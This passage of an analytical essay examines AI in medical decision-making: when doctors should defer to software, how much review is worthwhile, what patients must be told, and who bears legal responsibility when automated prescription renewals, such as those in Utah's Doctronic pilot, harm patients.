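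If the system has a better record than the doctor, that is a strong reason for her to defer to it. Suppose a decision has two options, the system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the system will be right in 77% of those. The doctor should follow the system if she knows nothing else, but she often has other information. In Pozzi and colleagues' example, she has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about bad experiences with blood thinners. The system's average record doesn't show how well it does when it lacks such facts.

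Others want the doctor to make the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them, and the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization make similar recommendations. Pozzi and colleagues object that these rules don't explain when overriding is justified. A right to override is still useful in an emergency, but it doesn't help the doctor decide whether to use it.

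Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that a disagreement over a diagnosis should trigger a second opinion from another doctor. This uses doctors' scarce time well if disagreements are rare, and Doctronic's reviewers in Utah do something similar. But a patient with a clot in the lung may need treatment before the second opinion arrives, and the second doctor may suggest a third treatment. The rule also misses cases where the doctor and the system agree on the wrong answer, which would be seven or eight of every 1,000 cases in the example with 95% and 85%.

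Pozzi and colleagues prefer to treat disagreement as information about the case. The doctor and the system may differ in their evidence, how they weigh the same risks, or their goals for the patient. Depending on the reason, the doctor might repeat a test, consult a specialist or choose a compromise, such as a shorter course of blood thinners. The sepsis study offers some support for this view, since doctors who were shown poor advice often did well by adapting it. But compromise isn't always wise, because a shorter course could expose the patient to bleeding without giving enough protection against another clot.

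Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for handling disagreements. That leaves a busy doctor with little guidance, and a modest rule would be better than none. She could record her own choice before seeing the system's, at least in difficult cases. If they differ, she should look for a fact the system lacked or a goal it didn't account for. If she finds neither, and the system has a better record with similar patients, she should usually follow it. If she can't reverse the decision, she should ask a colleague if there is time.

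### How much should doctors review?

A hospital can ask doctors to approve each decision before it takes effect, review decisions afterwards, or audit a random sample. It can also rely on the system to escalate difficult cases. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, 20 of them wrong, each review takes two minutes, and a reviewer catches half of the errors in the decisions she reviews.

| Supervision | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Doctors' time per month |
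|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | About 10, before they affect anyone | Errors that look plausible from the notes | 33 hours |
| Review afterwards | About 10, but only in time if harm develops slowly | The same, plus errors that do harm at once | 33 hours |
| Random audit of 5% | Frequent or growing errors | Most individual errors | Under 2 hours |
| Escalation of 28%, as in Doctronic's first results | Errors in cases that the system recognises as difficult | Errors in cases that look routine to the system | 9 hours or more |

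Approval is the only one of these that can stop an irreversible mistake in a case the system classifies as routine, so it is worth the labour before an operation. It is harder to justify for routine prescriptions. If reviewers wrongly overrode 3% of correct decisions, they would remove about 10 errors a month and add 29. Reviewing everything afterwards takes just as long and protects patients less, so it makes sense mainly as a temporary step, as in Doctronic's second phase.

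Random audits are good at showing when a system is getting worse. A doctor who approves one case at a time may not notice a gradual decline, and Sánchez describes a sepsis model whose poor performance went undetected in routine use. In the example, an audit of 50 cases would find an error about once every two months. If the error rate rose to 10%, it would find two or three a month. The hospital could then suspend the system, though too late for the first patients affected. Auditors should contact some of the patients as well as reading the notes, which may omit the fact that made the decision wrong.

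Escalation, in which the system refers difficult cases to a doctor, saves the most time for the protection it gives, provided the system can identify those cases. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, a similar approach cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But the system can't escalate a case based on information it lacks, so escalation also requires a random audit of the cases it did not refer.

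A hospital could test the doctors who review the system's recommendations by occasionally giving them one it knows to be wrong, among others it knows to be right, and intercepting their decisions before they affect a patient. After a few hundred such tests, it would have reasonable estimates of how many errors the doctors catch and how much good advice they reject. If they reject too much good advice, the hospital should send them fewer cases and choose the ones the system is more likely to get wrong.

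## What must patients be told, and how do their own values count?

Before treating a patient, a doctor normally needs her informed consent. The patient must know the main risks and benefits of the treatment and the alternatives to it, and she must choose freely. The doctor has to mention any "material" risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. British courts and roughly half of American states use this test. In most other states, the test is what doctors customarily disclose.

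Suppose a woman of 78 has failing kidneys. If she goes to hospital for dialysis three days a week, she can expect to live for three years. If she has only drugs and nursing to control her symptoms, she can expect two years, nearly all of them at home. She would prefer the two years at home. The hospital's software recommends dialysis, because it ranks treatments by expected survival.

A doctor could explain the risks of dialysis to a patient thoroughly and never mention that an AI system was involved in the decision. People who think the doctor owes the patient more may have any of three duties in mind.

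| Possible duty | What she would hear | How it could help her |
|---|---|---|
| Say that AI is used | Software helped to produce this recommendation | She can ask about it |
| Say what it maximises | The software ranks treatments by how long patients live | She can see that it ignores her wish to be at home |
| Offer a human decision | A kidney specialist can decide with you instead | She can explain what matters to her |

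Most of the debate is about whether to tell patients that AI is used. For a patient considering dialysis, that is probably the least useful disclosure, because it wouldn't tell her why the software recommends it.

### Must a doctor mention the software?

In an early and influential legal study, *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen imagined a doctor who recommends removing a man's prostate instead of monitoring his cancer. She explains the risks of the operation, but not that an AI system suggested it. Cohen concluded that American courts probably wouldn't hold her liable for that omission. Doctors don't list everything that influences their advice, which may include "vague memories from a medical school lecture" and how their last 30 patients did.

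Cohen thought a doctor would have a weaker case for not disclosing the use of AI if the patient asked about it, if the system was very opaque, if it played an unusually large role in the decision, or if the hospital used it to save money. He also thought the duty to disclose was probably strongest when a doctor has no good reason to believe the recommendation is correct. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, reply that disclosure is the wrong remedy in that case, because a doctor who has good reason to think a tool is faulty shouldn't use it, whether or not the patient agrees.

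Many ethicists think doctors should tell patients when they use AI, even where the law doesn't require it. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects four arguments for this view.

One argument for telling patients about the use of AI is that these systems can perform badly in a new hospital or be biased against some groups of patients, and doctors may not notice. Hatherley replies that developers and hospitals should deal with these problems before anyone uses the system, instead of asking patients to accept them. He also sees a double standard, because nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own unconscious biases.

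According to the argument from rights, patients have a right to refuse AI involvement in their care, and they can't exercise it if they don't know AI is involved. Hatherley considers this right too broad to be plausible.

Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that information is material, and so should be disclosed, if it would lead many patients to change their decisions, and that AI involvement probably would. Hatherley objects that in a homophobic society the same test would oblige gay doctors to reveal their sexuality. This is a strong objection to letting patients' reactions determine what doctors must disclose. He adds that although people often distrust advice from algorithms, there was no evidence that they distrust doctors who use such advice.

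The last argument, about autonomy, is that software can contain values the patient doesn't share. DreaMed Advisor Pro, for example, recommends insulin doses that keep glucose under control, but some patients would accept higher glucose to reduce the risk of it falling too low. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows what the software is designed to prioritise can still discuss the options with the patient.

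He also worries that disclosure could help a hospital avoid accountability for using a poor system, because it could point out that the patient knew about the system. Spector-Bagdady and London share this concern, noting that patients rarely read or understand long consent forms and often can't get treatment at a clinic without accepting them. But the danger comes from treating disclosure as a waiver. A surgeon who warns a patient that an operation could kill her is still liable if she performs it carelessly, and the law could treat warnings about AI in the same way.

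### When the software makes the decision

Hatherley limits his case to decision support. Most of his replies depend on this limit, because they assume a doctor considers the software's advice and then decides.

His reply about autonomy fails if the software decides alone. If it books the woman's dialysis because dialysis maximises survival, no doctor has asked whether she would prefer to stay at home. She might still refuse when she arrives at the hospital, but perhaps nobody will have told her that staying at home was a reasonable option.

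The comparison with a half-remembered lecture also fails, because an autonomous system replaces a doctor's judgement, whereas a lecture only influences it. The law already treats who provides treatment as important in some circumstances. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a surgeon commits battery by operating, without the patient's consent, in place of the surgeon the patient chose. A patient who wrongly believes that a doctor has considered her case is similarly mistaken about who is treating her, which, unlike a doctor's sexuality, is a fact about her care.

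Hatherley's reply about risk is stronger, since nobody should use an unsafe system whether or not patients are told about it. But even a well-tested system makes some mistakes, and a patient who knows that no doctor will check the result has a reason to mention a fact the software didn't prompt for.

There is therefore a strong case for telling patients when software made the decision, even if doctors needn't mention every program that advises them. The difficult cases fall between the two, such as when a doctor routinely approves whatever the software recommends. The doctor is formally using decision support, but the software has the outsized role that Cohen described. Patients should know about that role, however the hospital classifies the software.

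When patients deal with the software directly, they should at least know that it isn't a person. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* treats this as a minimum, and Doctronic's renewal service in Utah already tells patients. For other uses, IHI, an American organisation that works to improve health care, suggests matching the notice to the use. A hospital could announce publicly that it uses AI to draft doctors' notes, and tell patients individually about more significant uses. A recommendation about dialysis would clearly require individual notice.

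### What patients say they want

Dhruv Khullar and colleagues surveyed 926 American adults in 2019. About 66% said it was "very important" that someone tell them if AI played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and another 30% said it was "somewhat important".

In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In a survey of 2,039 American adults that Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt published in 2025, about two-thirds had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly.

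These results support a duty to disclose less strongly than they seem to. It is easy for respondents to say that information is important, and their answers don't show whether they would change their treatment because of it. "Played a big role" could mean that the software advised a doctor or that it replaced her. Opinions may also have changed as people have become used to AI. No question covered whether patients would want to know what the software was designed to achieve.

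A more recent British study was smaller but more detailed. Between March and April 2026, the Health Foundation, a charity, and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), published by Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, participants' top priority was accuracy, and they considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. Workshops like these can reveal people's reasons, but 78 people are too few to show how common a view is.

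Telling patients that AI is involved may also harm their care. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes a University of Edinburgh study which found that patients could be less likely to reveal sensitive information, such as a history of substance abuse, if they knew AI was processing their consultation. The article doesn't give the size of the study or of the effect. If the finding is right, it is a particular problem for services that rely on the patient's own account. A man who hides his drinking from a prescribing program might get a drug that is dangerous with alcohol.

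Keeping the AI secret would be a poor way to get patients to speak openly, because a patient who found out later might trust both the doctor and the software less. The hospital could instead tell patients who will see their answers and let them discuss sensitive subjects with a person. Researchers could then test whether these measures make patients more open.

### Britain's proposed right to know

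The British commission on regulating medical AI wants patients to know when AI is involved in their care. The press has described this as a possible right to know, while the MHRA calls it a "new expectation to be informed". The wording matters because patients can usually enforce a right, but may only be able to complain if an expectation isn't met.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepts this recommendation. The law firm Burges Salmon's article *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) points out that the response doesn't immediately change the law, although it makes transparency one of ten priorities for the following year. Telling the woman with kidney failure about the AI wouldn't by itself give her a right to refuse it or to know that it ranks treatments by survival.

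In a policy brief, Global Health Hub Germany (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act determines whether a system is legal but doesn't ensure that patients are meaningfully informed about it.

### A system with one fixed goal

Doctors used to decide what was good for their patients without much discussion. Medicine has gradually replaced this paternalism with shared decision-making, in which the doctor explains the options and the patient says what matters to her. In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that AI could bring paternalism back. Her main example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, a since-discontinued system that ranked cancer treatments. She objected that it put length of life first, whatever the patient wanted.

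McDougall's remedy was to build "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's own values determine the ranking. The woman could enter how a year on dialysis compares with a year at home. If she considers it worth 0.6 of a year at home, three years of dialysis are worth 1.8 years at home to her. That is less than the two years she can expect without dialysis, so the software should recommend staying at home. If her brother, with the same illness, puts a year on dialysis at 0.9, three years are worth 2.7 to him, so the software should recommend dialysis.

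This is a time trade-off that uses the patient's own answer instead of a public average. The recommendation changes at the point where the patient considers a year on dialysis worth two-thirds of a year at home.

Ezio Di Nucci, another bioethicist, replied that a system which only ranks treatments doesn't make the decision, since the doctor and patient can discuss the ranking and reject it. That is true, but a ranking can still influence the decision, as the software's recommendations did in the study of difficult sepsis cases.

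A better reply is that doctors impose values too. Hatherley points out that doctors differ in how much evidence they need before diagnosing an illness. A specialist who has spent her career keeping people alive may describe staying at home as giving up. Software with an openly stated goal could be easier to challenge than the specialist's habits, which she may not recognise. But the patient can change doctors more easily than she can avoid widely used software.

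McDougall's argument doesn't depend on doctors being unbiased. If software can take a patient's values into account, a hospital needs a good reason to use a version that ignores them. Fairness to other patients may be such a reason when they compete for something scarce, but the choice about dialysis mainly affects the woman herself.

Adapting to her values takes more than one question. Her answer of 0.6 is close to the threshold of 0.67, so slightly different wording of the question might have reversed the recommendation. People also discover what they want by talking, and few know what dialysis is like before they try it. The software should refer close cases like hers to a doctor, who could suggest a month of dialysis with an agreed date for deciding whether to continue.

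### Predicting what a silent patient would want

Suppose the woman tries dialysis, then has a severe stroke and can no longer communicate. If she has left no instructions, doctors usually ask her family what she would have chosen. Relatives often get this wrong. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies that asked relatives to predict patients' answers to questions about hypothetical treatment, and the relatives were right 68% of the time.

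In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various conditions, and find which characteristics, such as age, go with which answers. Doctors could then estimate what a patient with the same characteristics would probably want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a typical member of a group, when the point is to respect her own choice.

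In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version based on a language model. It would work roughly as follows:

- The developers collect material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts and records of past treatment decisions, ideally with permission she gave in advance.
- They train a general language model further on this material, so that its answers become more like hers.
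- Doctors describe her condition and the options, and the model predicts which she would choose.
- Her family and doctors consider the prediction alongside what they know about her.

This answers the complaint about groups better, but it creates other problems. Her emails may contain things she never wanted her children or doctors to see. People write for an audience, and someone who jokes online that she would rather die than live in a nursing home may not mean it. The model could produce a confident answer about dialysis from messages that never mention illness. Some patients would also prefer their family to decide, even if the family is more likely to be wrong, because they trust their relatives or care about what the family can accept. A hospital should therefore ask people in advance whether they want anyone to use such a model.

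There is still little evidence about its accuracy. The most relevant test may be by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), though it did not concern medical treatment. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted how each person would answer a standard social survey. The predictions were right about 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers about 81% of the time.

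That is impressive, and it shows that even a perfect model couldn't always match people who change their minds. But opinions about politics and society are different from a decision to stop dialysis, and most patients who can't speak have never given a two-hour interview. A proper test would ask people about treatments while they are well, then compare how accurately the model, a close relative and a simple statistical formula predict their answers.

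An evaluation of a program that predicts patients' wishes should report more than its average accuracy. Suppose 80% of people would want to stop dialysis after a certain kind of stroke. A program that always answers "stop" would be right 80% of the time, which sounds better than most relatives would do, but it would be wrong about every patient who wanted to continue, and following it would make them die sooner against their wishes. Whether a prediction is good enough for a particular patient depends partly on how well the program recognises people who disagree with the majority.

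### The right to refuse AI

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. The weak form of this right covers decisions that software makes by itself, while the strong form covers any use of AI, even as advice to a doctor.

Ploug and Holm base the strong form of the right to refuse medical AI partly on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A patient might reasonably fear that a few companies will come to control medical AI, and not want to contribute to that. Hatherley replies that many people have reasonable concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but this doesn't give them a right to refuse every managed care practice. The strong right would also become very expensive once AI is part of ordinary scanners, because hospitals would have to keep a second set of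 equipment without it. Ploug and Holm accept that patients might then be able to demand only less AI.

The weak right is much easier to defend. A hospital can respect it and still use AI, even to help with the decision, as long as a doctor makes that decision. The right also gives the woman with kidney failure what she most needs, which is someone who can consider reasons the software doesn't take into account.

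Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to start or stop dialysis would surely qualify. Such decisions may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases the patient must have suitable safeguards. Britain relaxed its version in 2025 but kept strict limits on automated decisions that use health data.

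Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it generally doesn't apply if a doctor makes the decision. It may still apply if the doctor merely clicks "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a treatment recommendation that doctors almost always accept without considering it.

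### Refusing when no doctor is available

A patient's right to refuse AI is worth little if the alternative is no care. In Britain, Henrietta Hughes, a family doctor and the deputy chair of the commission, told reporters that some of her patients don't want to "talk to a robot" and that this is fine. They can refuse easily because the AI only takes notes and she is already in the room. The woman with kidney failure might have to choose between a decision from the software today and an appointment with a specialist in five months, and she could die before then.

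Her agreement could still be voluntary. A patient with only one effective treatment can consent to it, and adding an autonomous system gives her more choice than a long waiting list alone. The situation is worse if the hospital created the wait by replacing its specialists with the software. The Council of Europe warns that regions short of staff may get better access to chatbots while still having too few doctors available, particularly if health services treat AI as a substitute for face-to-face care.

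A Council of Europe committee (2023) says that care should be taken not to put patients in a worse position if AI isn't used. No hospital can fully guarantee this, because if the software is better than the available doctors, patients who refuse it will get worse care. But the hospital can avoid adding penalties, such as a higher fee or a place at the back of the queue. It could also reserve some specialist appointments for patients who refuse, and publish how long they wait. If the wait is so long that almost nobody can realistically refuse, the hospital shouldn't cite patients' consent as evidence that they wanted software to decide.

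## Who is responsible when a delegated decision harms a patient?

Suppose a 67-year-old man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. His kidneys have begun to fail, but he doesn't know it. When he asks a clinic's software for another 90 days of tablets, he mentions that he is tired and that his ankles are swollen. The software doesn't treat these as possible signs of kidney trouble, and renews the prescription. Lisinopril can raise potassium in the blood, especially when the kidneys can't remove it. Five weeks later his heart stops. Paramedics revive him, but he has permanent brain damage.

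The clinic bought the software from a developer. The state had suspended a licensing rule so that the software could send prescriptions by itself. The prescription in this case carried the name of a doctor who never saw it.

The man's family may want someone to admit to wronging him, which is a question of moral responsibility. They also need money for his care, which depends on legal liability. And they may want to know what went wrong and that it won't happen to anyone else. Different people can be responsible for each of these. A developer might owe compensation without deserving blame, while a doctor who owes no compensation might still be the right person to explain what happened.

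### Is anybody to blame?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can injure people without anyone being responsible. People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have foreseen and controlled it. But the maker of a learning machine doesn't write its behaviour rule by rule, and both the maker and the operator may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

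Matthias's argument doesn't fit the man's injury well, because people had foreseen this kind of failure, even though nobody could have known that the software would fail him in particular. In its May memo on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had warned that pharmacy records can miss kidney disease. Drug Topics (2026) published a similar objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril but Doctronic's software can't. A developer who knows about such a weakness and does nothing is responsible for that choice, however opaque the software is. The argument is stronger for a system that learns its own treatment policy, because it might adopt a harmful pattern of doses that no specialist would think to test for.

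Luciano Floridi proposed in 2016 that everyone whose actions contributed to a harm should bear some responsibility for it, even if none of them was at fault. This would give each of them a reason to prevent similar harm, although each may also leave prevention to the others.

Another solution is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior person could agree to answer for whatever a military robot does. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic came close to such a promise when he told IT Brief UK, "we will take the risk." This is reasonable if the person who makes the promise controls the software and can pay for the damage. Requiring the same promise from a junior doctor, who can do neither, would be unfair.

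In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over it. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice.

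The doctor named on the man's prescription could end up in this position. Nolla's chief executive has said that its acne prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them, according to HealthDay. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents the named doctor as an accountable practitioner behind every order. But being named on a prescription doesn't give her any control over the decision. The licensing division partly recognises this in the state's agreement with Doctronic, where it promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if she has no direct contact with the patient, although the patient can still sue her.

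### What the man would have to prove

Most of the man's possible claims are for negligence. He must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this failure caused his injury.

| Defendant | What he would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor in her position would have checked the renewal | She may never have become his doctor in law |
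| Clinic | It was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the software | It may have followed the developer's instructions and seen no earlier errors |
| Developer | It designed the software carelessly, or the software was a defective product | The developer holds most of the technical evidence |
| State | Officials were careless in approving the service, and the law allows the claim | Utah law gives the state broad immunity for decisions about permits and approvals |

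The claim against the clinic is harder to make than it would be if a nurse had made the same mistake. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's negligence, but software isn't an employee and can't be negligent in law. The man therefore has to show that a person was careless or that a procedure was inadequate. The claim against the state is the weakest. Doctronic has agreed to protect state officials from the cost of claims arising from its pilot.

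The patient must also prove that better care would probably have prevented the injury. Suppose there was a 70% chance that a doctor's questions would have led to a blood test in time, and an 80% chance that stopping the tablets would then have prevented the injury. The combined chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, which is enough because it is above 50%. If the chance of a timely test was only 60%, the combined chance falls to 48% and the claim normally fails completely. Some American states, however, award part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery.

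In Utah, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury assigns 50% to the developer, 30% to the clinic, 10% to the doctor and 10% to the patient for missing his check-ups, the patient can collect 90% of his losses. If the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, the patient gets only 40%. Clinics that buy from small start-ups should therefore check the developer's insurance as well as its software.

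To prove any of this, the man needs to know what the software did. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but Doctronic's agreement exempts its software from this requirement. Federal privacy law may let him see whatever the company holds. The company's duty to report injuries to the state doesn't entitle him to an explanation.

The clinic should explain the decision to his family, with the developer's help, whether or not either was at fault. The developer should also search for other patients who reported similar symptoms while taking the drug, since the software may have made the same mistake with them. A court can award the man damages even if nobody explains the decision or searches for other patients.

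### Following or rejecting the software's advice

Suppose the doctor reviewed the renewal before it went out, as Utah's pilot required in its first phase, and approved it. A court would compare her with a competent doctor in similar circumstances. Michael LeTang, a risk manager, said in Medscape's *When Could You Be Sued for AI Malpractice?* (2023) that doctors remain liable for a bad decision even if AI is driving it.

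In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the combinations of an AI's advice and a physician's response to it. The table covers the cases where the patient is injured.

| Software recommends | Doctor's response | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows | No |
| Standard care | Rejects | Yes |
| Unusual care | Follows | Yes |
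| Unusual care | Rejects | No |

A doctor is liable only when she departs from standard care, whatever the software advised. This rule protects patients from experiments, but it also gives her a reason to ignore a system that has found something better than usual practice. It can excuse poor practice too. If busy doctors commonly renew blood pressure tablets after a brief look at the request, her lawyers can argue that she did what most doctors do.

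Courts sometimes reject that argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat company liable for not supplying working radios, which would have warned its crews of a storm, even though few tugboat companies supplied them. Judges have usually deferred more to doctors' customs than to tugboat owners', but they might make an exception for cheap software with strong evidence that it prevents deaths.

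A doctor's liability changes more clearly once most doctors use such software, because using it is then part of standard care. A doctor who doesn't consult it may be negligent, and one who rejects its advice should record why. Accepting everything it recommends still won't be safe. If the software is well known to perform poorly for patients with kidney disease, for example, competent doctors will check for kidney disease.

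Experiments with mock jurors suggest AI advice may already matter more than the table implies. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor in hypothetical cases. Accepting AI advice to provide standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting AI advice to provide unusual care didn't protect her in the same way. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about 73% did when AI had detected the bleed.

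These participants read short descriptions, without the expert witnesses and long deliberation of a real trial. Still, a doctor who hears about such results may start ordering every test the software suggests, to avoid leaving evidence that she ignored a warning. Patients would then have unnecessary tests, and her review would catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

### What liability does to doctors and developers

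A doctor can also avoid some risks by not using the software. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models how this might affect patients and developers. It covers liability under a 2024 federal rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms, but not malpractice.

In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatments, one of which is right. The software is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, and improving it for them costs the developer more than improving it for others. The doctor knows how accurate it is. If she follows a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient, she may have to pay, but the developer doesn't. The developer earns a fee each time she uses the software.

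She consults the software only when she is unsure enough for its advice to be worth the cost. If the benefit of the right treatment counts as 1, the share of disadvantaged patients for whom she uses it is

$$s = 2\rho - 1 - 2(1-\rho)L - 2k$$

where ρ is the software's accuracy for these patients, *L* is how much the liability for an error matters to her, and *k* is the net cost of using the software. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and *k* is 0.05. Without liability, she uses the software for 50% of disadvantaged patients. If *L* rises to 0.5, she uses it for 30%. If the developer responds by raising the accuracy to 0.9, she uses it for 60%.

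Luan and colleagues found that more liability can first reduce and then increase the use of AI for disadvantaged patients. At low levels, liability mostly discourages doctors from using the software. At higher levels, the developer loses enough business that it invests in accuracy for the disadvantaged group, and eventually makes the software equally accurate for both groups. This happens only under some combinations of fees and costs. They also found that requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off, because the developer may achieve it mainly by reducing accuracy for the advantaged group.

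The model helps identify possible effects, but it contains no data on what doctors do. It also assumes that liability disappears once accuracy is equal, which the federal rule doesn't guarantee. Malpractice law could have different effects, since it covers all patients and may eventually penalise doctors for not using AI. The federal government has told its agencies to give less priority to cases about unequal effects, so liability under the federal rule may be low in practice.

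The model may give a reason to make developers of autonomous systems directly liable. A doctor who decides whether to consult software for each patient can put pressure on its developer by using it less. The doctor whose name appears on the man's prescription did not decide whether to use the system for him, so suing her would put little pressure on the developer to improve the system's questions about kidneys.

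### Is the software a defective product?

Product liability law lets patients claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems used over the internet.

If the man lived in France and such software had injured him, he would have to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused his injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive would help him in several ways:

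- If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the software was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.
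- The developer can't avoid liability through its terms of service, or reduce it because the clinic was also careless.

A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. The defence would probably fail here, since doctors have long known about the danger of lisinopril in kidney failure.

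The directive doesn't help him sue the doctor or clinic for careless treatment. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, under which courts would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. He would therefore have to rely on French law for those claims.

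American law is less settled. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing criminal defendants before trial wasn't a product under New Jersey law. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Medical software that sends a prescription seems closer to a product than a book of medical advice does, because it acts on the patient's answers, but a court could disagree.

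Federal approval can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. A service operating only under Utah's waiver wouldn't have this protection. Patients can therefore sue more easily over lightly reviewed software than over a thoroughly reviewed device, which is reasonable only if the federal review is good enough to replace review by a court.

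### What the companies' contracts promise

In June 2026 Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, asked who would be liable for problems caused by an automated refill. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that he was speaking for himself. Utah says its agreements don't change patients' rights. For example, its summary of the Legion Health agreement states that the agreement doesn't waive any liability or legal remedies if a patient is harmed. A harmed patient therefore keeps any claims they already had, but the agreement doesn't establish whether those claims are good.

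Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI system, according to Fortune (2026). The company says this aligns the AI's legal responsibility with a doctor's. That overstates what insurance does. A policy can ensure money is available, but the insurer normally pays only if the company is liable or agrees to settle.

In its terms of service, Doctronic told patients that it couldn't be liable for malpractice, denied that the service created a doctor-patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, as California's Supreme Court did with a hospital's waiver in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963). But an injured patient who read them might never have called a lawyer.

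Michelle Mello criticised this arrangement in March. According to a summary of her paper, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), the disclaimers left it unclear who would answer for errors. The state office largely agreed in its May memo. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the kind of judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims, and proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit on damages for renewals.

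Later agreements are better. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla's acne service, forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for harm from the software's outputs. The office must see the terms before the service opens. It now says in its published answers that companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves. A young company's self-insurance is a weak guarantee, because the money may be gone when the patient needs it. The state should require a minimum amount of cover, paid for in advance.

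Even good contracts don't settle whether a company has the same duties as the doctor whose name is on the prescription. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

### A death from a system working as designed

Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody made an obvious mistake. Suppose a system renews and adjusts blood pressure drugs for 100,000 people. Under ordinary care, 60 of them would die of related causes in a year. With the system, 40 die. It saves 25 people, many of whom would have run out of tablets, but five others die because it doesn't require a blood test that a doctor would have insisted on. The developer knew about this trade-off and accepted it because total deaths fell. This time, the man is one of the five who die for lack of the test.

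If the software was working as designed, his copy had no unique fault, but the design itself can still be defective. In many American states, his family would have to show that the developer could have used a safer, reasonable alternative.

| Design | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 60 |
| The system as sold | 40 |
| The system with a blood test before every renewal | 47 |
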